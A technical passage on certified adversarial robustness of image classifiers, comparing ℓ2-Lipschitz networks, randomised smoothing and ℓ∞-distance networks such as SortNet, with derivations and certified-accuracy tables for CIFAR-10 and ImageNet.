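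A second experiment tests density more directly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences, some aimed at ℓ2 attacks and some at ℓ∞ attacks. When they plotted the average ℓ1 norm of each network's gradient against the average ℓ2 norm, the points fell almost exactly on one line, whichever defence was used. Penalising the ℓ1 norm made gradients smaller but not noticeably sparser. This is what one would expect if the gradient's entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance, as in the Gaussian-like row of the table. None of these networks was ℓ2-Lipschitz by construction, and one can infer little from the averages about the largest gradient near an image, on which a certificate depends. Still, the results give no reason to expect that limiting only the ℓ2 norm would make gradients sparse.

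The converted radius of an ℓ2-Lipschitz network need not shrink at higher resolution, even though √d grows. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, ℓ2 distances between images double along with √d. A new network can average each block, apply the old network and double the scores while staying 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Its ℓ2 radius is then twice the old one, so the converted ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Real high-resolution images also contain new detail, so this calculation doesn't settle how a trained network would behave on them.

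### Bounds taken one layer at a time

A natural way to improve on conversion would be to measure the network's sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations layer by layer. Since the later layers are already 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, only the first needs a new constant, one that takes an ℓ∞ change at the input to an ℓ2 change at the output. For a weight matrix W this constant is the ∞→2 norm:

‖W‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖Wx‖₂ over all x with ‖x‖∞ ≤ 1.

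If W is a d × d orthogonal matrix, ‖Wx‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ for every x. The longest vectors in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ are its corners, which have length √d, so ‖W‖∞→2 = √d for every such W. The later layers' constants all equal 1, so multiplying by them leaves √d, the same factor as in the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞.

Changing the shape of the first layer helps only by discarding information. A layer with more outputs than inputs can still preserve length, in which case its norm is also √d. If the layer has m < d outputs and orthonormal rows, its norm lies between √m and √d. The lower bound follows from averaging ‖Wx‖₂² over all corners of the cube, which gives the sum of the squared weights, here m. A layer that keeps m pixels and ignores the others attains √m. A layer that averages 2 × 2 blocks, with its rows scaled to unit length, cuts the number of values to a quarter, but its norm is still √d because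 it preserves the ℓ2 length of a uniform change in brightness.

The alternative is to measure every layer in ℓ∞, by its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is usually much worse. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so its absolute sum can be anything from 1 to √n for a layer of width n, and about 0.8√n if the weights look random. With n = 3,072, two such layers already give a bound of almost 2,000, compared with 55.4 from conversion. The bound can be far too high even for a tiny network. Consider the orthogonal matrix

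H = (1/√2) · [1, 1; 1, −1].

Suppose two layers each apply the matrix H = (1/√2)[[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The absolute values in each row of H sum to √2, so multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. But H² is the identity, so the true constant is 1. Using the ∞→2 norm for the first layer and the 2→∞ norm for the second lowers the bound to √2, which is still too high. Both bounds treat the layers separately, so they don't account for the second layer undoing the first.

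For layers that aren't orthogonal, even the ∞→2 norm of a single matrix can be hard to compute. For example, W could have one row for each edge of a graph, with 1 and −1 in the columns of the edge's two endpoints and zeros elsewhere. A corner x of the cube divides the vertices into two groups. Each edge between the groups adds 4 to ‖Wx‖₂², and the other edges add nothing. The squared norm is therefore four times the largest number of edges that a division can cut. Finding that number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for the exact norm exists unless P = NP.

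### Computing the ℓ∞ constant directly

Analysing all layers together can account for cancellation. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) mentions multiplying an ℓ2 constant by √d as one way to obtain an ℓ∞ bound, and proposes a direct calculation instead. For a network with two hidden layers, the gradient of a score difference has the form

∇g = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ c,

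where c contains the final weights and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices holding the slopes of the activation functions. With ReLU each slope is between 0 and 1. The ℓ1 norm of ∇g is the largest value of t · ∇g over all t with entries between −1 and 1. Treating the slopes as free variables turns the problem into maximising a polynomial in t, D₁ and D₂, and any upper limit on the maximum is a valid ℓ∞ constant. The method works for every norm whose unit ball can be described by polynomial inequalities.

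Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, provides another approach. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which replaces each activation function with inequalities that its inputs and outputs must satisfy. If an activation has slopes between 0 and 1 and its input changes by a, its output changes by some b with b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP adds up these inequalities with non-negative weights and looks for the smallest γ for which the total implies

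(change in g)² ≤ γ · ‖δ‖₂².

This makes √γ a valid ℓ2 constant. To obtain an ℓ∞ constant, we can replace the right-hand side with μ₁δ₁² + … + μ_dδ_d², where the μᵢ are non-negative variables in the program. Since no δᵢ² exceeds ‖δ‖∞², the square root of μ₁ + … + μ_d is a valid ℓ∞ constant. Setting every μᵢ to γ gives √d · √γ, the same constant we get by converting the LipSDP bound from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. The optimum is therefore never worse than this conversion, and it is better whenever unequal μᵢ allow a smaller sum. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) reports that a 2022 extension of LipSDP already covers bounds from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

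The obstacle is the size of the matrix in a semidefinite program of this kind, which has a row for every input and every neuron. A network with three hidden layers, each as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, would need more than 12,000 rows. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but reports severe scalability problems for the deep and wide networks used in practice. Exact calculation is harder still, since the methods surveyed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) take exponential time. These methods use mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, which splits the problem into ever smaller cases.

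Many ℓ2-Lipschitz networks also use the activation function MinMax, which sorts values in pairs. The original LipSDP doesn't cover MinMax, because it requires activation functions that act on each value separately. Hu and colleagues prove that MinMax is equivalent to rotating the values, taking the absolute value of half of them and rotating back. An absolute value has slopes between −1 and 1, so an inequality based on slopes applies to this form, though it is looser than the one for ReLU.

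Local bounds are easier to justify because a certificate needs a constant only for the cube around one image. If the cube is so small that no ReLU switches on or off inside it, the network is linear there, and one backward pass gives the exact gradient and its ℓ1 norm. As the cube grows, more activations can switch and the number of possible slopes multiplies, so the bound again becomes either slow to compute or loose. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that propagated bounds become uninformative on large domains. A local bound must also be calculated separately for each image, so a single forward pass no longer gives the certificate.

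Computing the exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant gains little when the gradient is dense. In a network of orthogonal layers, the length of the gradient tends to stay near its limit. If the gradient there is also Gaussian-like, its ℓ1 norm is about 0.8 times the worst case assumed by the conversion, and the exact constant can't be lower than this. Replacing the conversion with the exact constant would then enlarge the ℓ∞ radius by at most 25%, from 1.95/255 to 2.44/255 in the earlier example. Direct calculation is worthwhile only for networks whose gradients are much sparser.

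### Certified accuracy at the converted radii

An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, so published ℓ2 results at 108/255 can be compared with ℓ∞ results at 2/255. Hu and colleagues report results for their own network, LipNeXt, and for several earlier ones. One of these, BRONet (Bo-Han Lai and colleagues, 2025), builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. Some of the networks were trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

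| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 108/255 (ℓ∞ 1.95/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 47.1% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 54.5% |
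| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 55.8% |

SortNet, designed for ℓ∞, certifies 56.94% at 2/255 without generated data. It leads the other networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone by 8 to 14 points, and the largest LipNeXt, trained with generated data, comes within about a point of it. The comparison slightly favours the ℓ2 networks, because their results are for an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 and certifying exactly 2/255 under ℓ∞ requires 110.9/255. The largest LipNeXt loses 12.8 points between 72/255 and 108/255, and at that rate it would lose another point by 110.9/255.

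So at 2/255 a converted ℓ2 certificate is no longer negligible, though most recent progress comes from data. Generated images add 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy and almost as much to that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Without them, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt lowers its certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so further gains of this kind would need rapidly growing amounts of data. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt uses reduced-precision arithmetic, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

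SortNet's 56.94%, from 2022, is a minimum for what ℓ∞ methods can achieve. Much of the later work uses ordinary ReLU networks and a separate verifier. The basic tool, interval bound propagation, starts with the cube of allowed inputs and calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Training on these limits yields networks that are easy to verify but less accurate, while training on adversarial examples yields networks that are more accurate but harder to verify. The leading methods combine the two. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a second network, trained only on adversarial examples, and trains the verifiable network to imitate its internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the verifiable network to imitate the second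 network's outputs instead, and reports up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than with feature imitation in the same set-up.

Interval methods train directly against the ℓ∞ cube and can learn weights that keep the intervals narrow. Intervals grow in each layer by the row sums of absolute weights, which are large in a dense orthogonal matrix. Running interval propagation on an ℓ2-Lipschitz network would therefore usually give a worse result than dividing its certified ℓ2 radius by √d. De Palma describes Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing as most effective for the ℓ2 threat model. However, the best results of interval methods rely on verifying the trained network with branch and bound, which has a worst-case running time exponential in the size of the network.

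At 8/255 the converted certificates fall much further behind. The required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, or 443/255, more than four times the largest radius in Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. If certified accuracy kept falling at the rate seen between 72/255 and 108/255, it would reach zero at about 265/255 for the largest LipNeXt and at about 346/255 for AOL, which has the slowest decline in the table. Real curves may flatten before then, and a network trained for larger margins would lose accuracy at small radii and gain some at large ones, as AOL already does. But SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255, and an ℓ2 network would need to match that at a radius of 1.74, which is close to half the smallest distance between classes in the 10,000-image sample (about 1.8).

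On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and SortNet certifies 9.54% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. These percentages can't show which network is more robust in ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ equivalent of LipNeXt's radius depends on the input resolution, which Hu and colleagues don't state. At 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, the radius converts to 0.66/255. At 64 × 64, the size used for SortNet, it would convert to 2.3/255. If LipNeXt used the usual size, it would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.52 to guarantee 1/255, and the paper reports no accuracy for that radius.

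More parameters do help on ImageNet. Using 400 of the thousand classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times wider, which increased its size from 64 million to about a billion parameters. But higher accuracy at a fixed ℓ2 radius doesn't change the ℓ∞ radius it converts to. Certifying a larger ℓ∞ radius requires larger margins, and on 224 × 224 images each additional 1/255 in ℓ∞ requires another 1.52 in ℓ2.

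### The same limit in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing places no constraint on the layers of a network, yet its ℓ∞ guarantees have the same weakness. Brau and colleagues explain why. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and averaging the answers produces class probabilities that, after a suitable change of scale, are 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2. If the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

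(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By converting this radius, Salman and colleagues obtained good results for 2019 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing reaches larger ℓ2 radii than LipNeXt's published ones, so it can better afford to lose a factor of 55.4.

In randomized smoothing, the noise needed to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius grows with √d. If the top class wins 99% of the votes and the runner-up gets the other 1%, noise of standard deviation σ certifies an ℓ2 radius of 2.33σ. To guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, σ must then be about 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white. On a 224 × 224 image, the required ℓ2 radius is 12.2 and σ rises to 5.2, more than five times the whole range, which leaves little of the image to classify. Later theorems show that changing the noise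 distribution doesn't avoid this problem, because smoothing with noise of a usable strength can certify ℓ∞ radii only of order d^(−1/2).

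## Why do networks built for ℓ∞ certify so little under ℓ2?

An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r is also an ℓ2 certificate of radius r, but for an input with d dimensions the true ℓ2 radius can be up to √d times as large. For example, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 with an exact ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, or 1.74, if its gradient has 3,072 entries of equal size, but only 8/255 if its gradient has a single non-zero entry. In the best-known networks built for ℓ∞, each class score has a gradient with a single non-zero entry at almost every image, so calculating the ℓ2 certificate directly gives almost the same radius as converting the ℓ∞ certificate.

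### The ℓ∞-distance neuron

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, define the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron as

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

Training adjusts the stored vector w and the bias b. No activation function is necessary, because the distance is already nonlinear. A small output means the input is close to w, so the network uses the negatives of its final outputs as class scores.

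Suppose a neuron has three inputs, with w = (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) and b = 0, and receives x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The inputs differ from w by −0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the output is the largest absolute difference, 0.5. Raising the second input by 0.04 raises the output to 0.54. Moving the other two inputs by 0.04 has no effect, because their absolute differences stay below 0.5.

The proof that a network of these neurons is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ has three steps:

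1. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − y‖∞ + ‖y − w‖∞, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. The bias cancels, so |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖∞.
2. If the input of a layer moves by r in ℓ∞, each of its neurons moves by at most r. The largest of these movements is also at most r, however many neurons the layer has.
3. Each layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and so is the whole network.

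A margin of M therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of M/2. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also had to adapt batch normalisation, a standard training aid that shifts and rescales each neuron's output. They kept the shift but dropped the rescaling because it would have changed the Lipschitz constant.

### One pixel value per score

Near the input x in the example, the neuron's output is exactly x₂ − 0.4. Its gradient is (0, 1, 0), and the other two inputs don't affect the output until one of them becomes the furthest from its stored value. For every ℓ∞-distance neuron, wherever a single coordinate j has the largest difference, the output is ±(x_j − w_j) + b.

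Near almost any image, a neuron in the second layer likewise depends only on one neuron in the first layer, which depends only on one channel value of one pixel. The same pattern continues through the later layers, so each class score equals plus or minus a single channel value, plus a constant. The exceptions are inputs where two coordinates tie and the gradient changes abruptly, which have zero volume.

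The gradient of each score therefore has one non-zero entry, of size 1, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are both 1. An ℓ2 norm of 1 is the highest possible for a function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, because that constraint only limits the ℓ1 norm of the gradient to 1. Other gradients with an ℓ1 norm of 1 could have an ℓ2 norm as low as 1/√d, but those in an ℓ∞-distance net always have the maximum. Calculating each score's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant exactly would give 1, the value that the conversion already assumes.

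The certificate depends on the difference between two scores, however, and this leaves room for a small gain. Let g be the top score minus a rival's score. Its gradient takes one of three forms:

| Channel values that the two scores follow | ‖∇g‖₁ | ‖∇g‖₂ | ℓ2 radius if this holds throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different values | 2 | √2 | M/√2 |
| The same value, with opposite signs | 2 | 2 | M/2 |
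| The same value, with the same sign | 0 | 0 | Unlimited |

If a network's whole list of scores moves by no more than the input in ℓ2, the certified radius is M/√2, where M is the margin between the top two scores. A network built for ℓ∞ guarantees this limit only for each score separately. Two of its scores can therefore follow the same value with opposite signs, and the gap between them then changes twice as fast as the input. A certificate based on one global constant has to allow for this, which gives a radius of M/2, the same as in ℓ∞.

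A local analysis could increase the certified ℓ2 radius by up to a factor of √2, for example from 8/255 to 11.3/255, by showing that the top score and each rival follow different values throughout the ball around an image. A single forward pass isn't enough, because it identifies only the values the scores follow at the image itself.

### SortNet averages over a few values

SortNet, the generalisation by Zhang and colleagues, uses more than the largest difference. Each neuron adds its own bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest as a₍₁₎ ≥ a₍₂₎ ≥ …, and outputs

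w₁a₍₁₎ + w₂a₍₂₎ + … + w_n a₍ₙ₎, with |w₁| + … + |w_n| ≤ 1.

Setting w₁ = 1 and the other weights to 0 gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting thousands of values for every neuron is slow, so Zhang and colleagues trained a version with fixed weights wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. With these weights, training can avoid sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest of those that remain. The average result equals the weighted sum, because the i-th largest value is the largest remaining only when it is kept, with probability 1 − ρ, and all i − 1 larger values are dropped, with probability ρ^(i−1).

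With ρ = 0.3, the weights for the three-input example are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063. The sorted differences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the output is about 0.447. The gradient is (−0.21, 0.7, 0.063), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.97 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.73.

Zhang and colleagues studied only ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 bound that follows is a calculation from their definition. While the order of the differences stays the same, the gradient of a neuron contains the weights wᵢ in some order, with signs. For many inputs, its squared ℓ2 norm is

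(1 − ρ)² · (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …) = (1 − ρ)²/(1 − ρ²) = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

If the first layer uses these weights, an ℓ2 perturbation of length r moves each of its neurons by at most cr, where c = √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). The later layers are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so they can't increase the largest movement, and each score also moves by at most cr. The ℓ2 radius is then M/(2c), which is larger than the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of 1/c. For the values of ρ that Zhang and colleagues chose, the gain is small:

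| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | ρ | Gain 1/c | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.36 | 0.136 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.387 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 9.3/255 |

Even this gain may not apply to the trained networks. Zhang and colleagues state that training drops neurons in the hidden layers but never drops input pixels, which corresponds to ρ = 0 in the first layer and would make it an ordinary ℓ∞-distance layer with c = 1. The later layers would still average over several neurons, but those neurons could all follow the same pixel value, so the guaranteed gain would disappear. If every path through the network instead led to a different pixel value, the five later layers of the CIFAR-10 network would reduce the ℓ2 norm of each score's gradient by a factor of 2.1 for ρ = 0.15 and 3.6 for ρ = 0.25. The largest possible factor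 in 3,072 dimensions is 55.4.

A larger ρ in the first layer would improve the ℓ2 guarantee. Turning an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 into an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a gain of 4.5, and so a ρ of about 0.91. Zhang and colleagues tested only values from 0 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and usually found the best ℓ∞ accuracy near 0.3, often more than five points above the accuracy at ρ = 0.

The general SortNet definition doesn't require sparse gradients. A first-layer neuron with n inputs and equal weights of 1/n would average all the absolute differences and have an ℓ2 constant of 1/√n. The fixed weights of the trained version rule this out. After training, Zhang and colleagues discard all but the ten largest terms because the remaining weights are too small to matter.

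### How training and prediction heads affect the argument

Sparse gradients also make ℓ∞-distance nets hard to train. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained one directly, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in a full pass through the data. So they trained with a smoother neuron, ‖x − w‖_p + b, raising p gradually from 8 to 1,000 and setting it to infinity for the last few passes. In the three-input example, the gradient at p = 8 is about (−0.18, 0.87, 0.001), so the first input also receives a useful training signal. On CIFAR-10, smoothing alone raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 7.02% to 32.56%.

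The denser gradients exist only during training. The finished network uses p = ∞, so its gradients again have only one nonzero entry and its ℓ∞ certificate is valid. At finite p, a layer with n inputs can have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant as large as n^(1/p). *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* calculates that the constant for the whole six-layer CIFAR-10 network can therefore reach about 568 at p = 8. By the same formula, the upper bound is about 1.05 at p = 1,000.

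The large constant early in training also caused a problem for the original training method, which used a hinge loss that penalises every image whose margin falls below a threshold. Certifying 8/255 requires a margin of 16/255, but the method worked best with a threshold of 80/255, and only 1.62% of training images ended up above it. A margin of 80/255 guarantees little robustness while the network may stretch distances by a factor of hundreds, and the margins collapsed as p rose. Without changing the architecture, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* solved this by relying mainly on cross-entropy loss at first and gradually shifting to a hinge loss that ignores misclassified images.

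Even the penalty on large weights had to match the norm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that the standard ℓ2 penalty lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32.71% to 29.01%, while a penalty in the same ℓp norm as the neurons raised it to 33.30%.

Some versions add a prediction head, a small ordinary network on top of the ℓ∞-distance or SortNet layers. On CIFAR-10, the layers underneath turn an image into 5,120 features, and the head turns them into class scores. A head can combine many features that follow different pixel values, so the gradient of the whole network need not be sparse.

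But the certificate is hardly any stronger in ℓ2. If an image moves by up to ε in ℓ∞, each feature moves by at most ε, and interval bound propagation checks whether any combination of these changes can alter the prediction. An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can also move any one feature by up to ε, so the check gives the same radius. (With SortNet features, the possible gain of 1/c still applies.) The check allows all the features to move by ε at once, but an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε could not move them all that far if they depended on different pixels. A network with a head may therefore be much more robust in ℓ2 than its certificate indicates.

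### Certified accuracy in 2021 and 2022

The figures below are certified robust accuracies, with a separately trained model for each radius. The figures for the improved training and for SortNet are medians of eight runs, so SortNet's are slightly lower than its best published results. The 2021 figures for MNIST at 0.1 and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 16/255 come from later runs of the original code.

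| Network | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | CIFAR-10 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, original training | 97.70% | 92.64% | 50.94% | 33.30% | 19.28% |
| ℓ∞-distance net with head | 97.60% | 93.09% | 51.05% | 35.42% | – |
| ℓ∞-distance net, improved training | 97.95% | 93.20% | 54.12% | 40.06% | 29.04% |
| SortNet | 98.07% | 93.38% | 56.22% | 40.08% | – |
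| SortNet with head | – | – | 56.47% | 39.51% | – |
| **Radius guaranteed in ℓ2** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

At 8/255, most of the progress came from better training. The new loss added almost seven points to the same architecture, while SortNet's median is only 0.02 points higher. At 2/255, SortNet leads by about two points. All these networks date from 2021 and 2022, so current methods may certify more than about 40% at 8/255.

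On CIFAR-10, all the ℓ2 guarantees are far below 36/255, the smallest of the usual test radii. Even multiplied by the local factor of √2, the largest radius in the table, 16/255, would be only 22.6/255.

Training for a larger ℓ∞ radius doesn't look promising either. With the improved training, certified accuracy drops by 11 points between 8/255 and 16/255. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, at about 30/255. That is below the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, at which ℓ2-Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt certify most test images.

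On MNIST, converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 can't give the usual ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of the uniform grey image, so images from two different classes can't both have a certified ℓ∞ radius above 0.5, which is less than a third of 1.58.

### Weak certificates and fragile classifiers

A small certified radius doesn't prove that a small perturbation can change the prediction. The size of the perturbation an attack needs depends on whether it has to raise or lower a distance. In the three-input example, raising the output from 0.5 to 0.7 means moving one input by 0.2. Lowering it to 0.3 means moving the second input by 0.2 and the first by 0.1, because the first input is 0.4 from its stored value and would otherwise keep the output at 0.4. With thousands of inputs, lowering a distance can mean changing thousands of values.

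This explains the earlier example, where images a and b differ by 0.1 in all 3,072 values and the classifier picks whichever is nearer in ℓ∞. The certified radius of 0.05 at a accounts for a perturbation that lowers a's score and raises b's score equally. But raising b's score requires moving every value towards b. The shortest successful ℓ2 attack mainly lowers a's score by moving a single value, and has length about 0.1.

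The true ℓ2 radius is therefore twice the certified one, but still only about 1/28 of the best possible radius of 2.77, so the classifier itself accounts for more of the shortfall than the certificate does.

Other classifiers with the same kind of gradient are much more robust than their certificates. Suppose a classifier labels a CIFAR-10-sized image "light" if its k-th largest channel value is above 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. The k-th largest value is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and its gradient has a single non-zero entry almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can compute it exactly. For a completely black image, the certified radius is 0.5 in both norms, whatever k is:

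- If k = 1, raising a single channel value above 0.5 changes the label. The true ℓ2 radius is 0.5, the same as the certified radius.
- If k = 1,536, the attacker has to raise half of all the values above 0.5. The true ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × √1,536 ≈ 19.6, which is 39 times the certified radius.

The global Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases. When k = 1,536, changing a single value can change the label of an image with 1,535 white values and the rest black, and the constant must hold for that image too. A better ℓ2 certificate for the black image would have to account for how many values must change together.

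A trained network could resemble either example, and the published evaluations test these networks in ℓ∞, where the certificates are nearly tight. With the improved training, 40.06% of CIFAR-10 test images were certified at 8/255, and 41.84% withstood a 100-step gradient attack of that size. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures. But a successful ℓ∞ attack of that size could have an ℓ2 length anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74, so the result doesn't determine robustness in ℓ2.

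An ℓ2 attack would give an upper limit on the true radius, but ordinary gradient attacks are poorly suited to these networks. The gradient of each of the ten class scores is non-zero for only one channel value, so the gradient of the loss has at most ten non-zero entries, and each step changes at most ten of the 3,072 input values. If such an attack failed, the cause might be the sparse gradient rather than the classifier's robustness. It would be more informative to take gradients from the smoothed ℓp version of the same network and test the resulting perturbation on the original.

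## Why can the same layers not be reused for the other norm?

Most ℓ2-Lipschitz networks rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its Euclidean length. There is no comparable set of matrices for ℓ∞, because the only square matrices that preserve ℓ∞ length reorder the input values and flip some of their signs. In an ℓ∞-Lipschitz network, a neuron that combines many values has to give most of them small weights, and no element-wise activation function can make up for this.

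### Matrices that preserve length

In two dimensions, an orthogonal matrix can rotate the plane by any angle. Under ℓ∞, the points at distance 1 from the origin form a square, and a linear map that preserves ℓ∞ length must map this square onto itself. Only eight maps do this: the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and four reflections. All eight are signed permutations, which are matrices with exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, in each row and column.

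The same is true in n dimensions. Suppose a square matrix W satisfies ‖Wx‖∞ = ‖x‖∞ for every x. The absolute values in each row must sum to at most 1, because otherwise some x with entries of ±1 would produce an output entry above 1. The vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere has norm 1, so column j of W must contain an entry of 1 or −1, and the other entries in that row must be zero. Each column therefore needs its own row. Since W has as many rows as columns, it can only reorder the inputs and change their signs. A layer with more outputs than inputs can add rows that mix values, but its output must still include every input value, up to sign.

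For finite p, take any two columns a and b of a matrix that preserves ℓp length. Both have length 1, and the p-th powers of the lengths of a + b and a − b are both 2. So the terms

|aₖ + bₖ|^p + |aₖ − bₖ|^p − 2|aₖ|^p − 2|bₖ|^p

add up to zero over all rows k. When p = 2, each term is zero whatever the entries are. When p is below 2, each term is negative unless aₖ or bₖ is zero, and when p is above 2, each is positive with the same exception. So unless p = 2, no two columns can have non-zero entries in the same row, and the matrix is again a signed permutation. This is the finite-dimensional case of the Banach–Lamperti theorem.

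An n × n orthogonal matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, about 4.7 million for n = 3,072, and gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. One method that Brau and colleagues describe starts with an unrestricted matrix θ and takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. Signed permutation matrices have no free parameters. Changing one into another changes some entry by at least 1, so training can't move between them in small steps.

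### What a limit on row sums does to a signal

A designer can give up exact preservation and only require the absolute values of the weights in each row to sum to at most 1. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but it usually shrinks its signal. If the inputs vary independently with standard deviation s, the output of a neuron with weights w has standard deviation ‖w‖₂ · s. A row of an orthogonal matrix has ‖w‖₂ = 1, so its output varies as much as the inputs do. If a row has 1,024 weights of equal size, the ℓ∞ limit caps each at 1/1,024 in magnitude, so its output varies at least 32 times less than the inputs. A second layer of this kind, with random signs, shrinks the signal by another factor of about 32. A row with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere avoids this shrinkage, but it only copies one input.

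An attacker who matches the signs of the perturbation to those of a row of weights can move the neuron's output by the full ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. Typical differences between images move it much less, so the margins are small compared with what the attacker can do. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it raises the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

### The absolute value and the OR function

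A standard Lipschitz network alternates norm-bounded affine layers with element-wise 1-Lipschitz activations. Under ℓ∞, the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix sum to at most 1. Todd Huster and colleagues proved in 2018 that such networks with ReLU activations can't approximate even the absolute value |x|, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse recount in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019).

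The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. If the output is a weighted sum of neurons, and the absolute weights total at most 1, the output can have a slope of 1 or −1 only if every contributing neuron does too. But a ReLU neuron has slope zero wherever its input is negative, so all contributing neurons would have to stay active, which would make the layer linear and unable to compute |x|. The usual formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two weights of 1, and halving them to meet the limit gives only |x|/2.

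Anil and colleagues prove a similar result for ℓ2. If an ℓ2-Lipschitz network uses element-wise activations that never decrease, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. They attribute this to the activation and conclude that a good one must preserve the length of the gradient. The activation |x| does this, and in one dimension it removes the limit on what the network can represent. Zhang and colleagues show that under ℓ∞ the limit returns with two or more inputs, whatever the element-wise activation.

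Their result is easiest to follow for the OR function, which takes d inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. The data points are the origin, with label 0, and e₁, …, e_d, with label 1, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. As with any data of zeros and ones, the best possible ℓ∞ radius is 1/2. The scores max(x) for class 1 and 1 − max(x) for class 0 achieve it, with a margin of 1 at every point.

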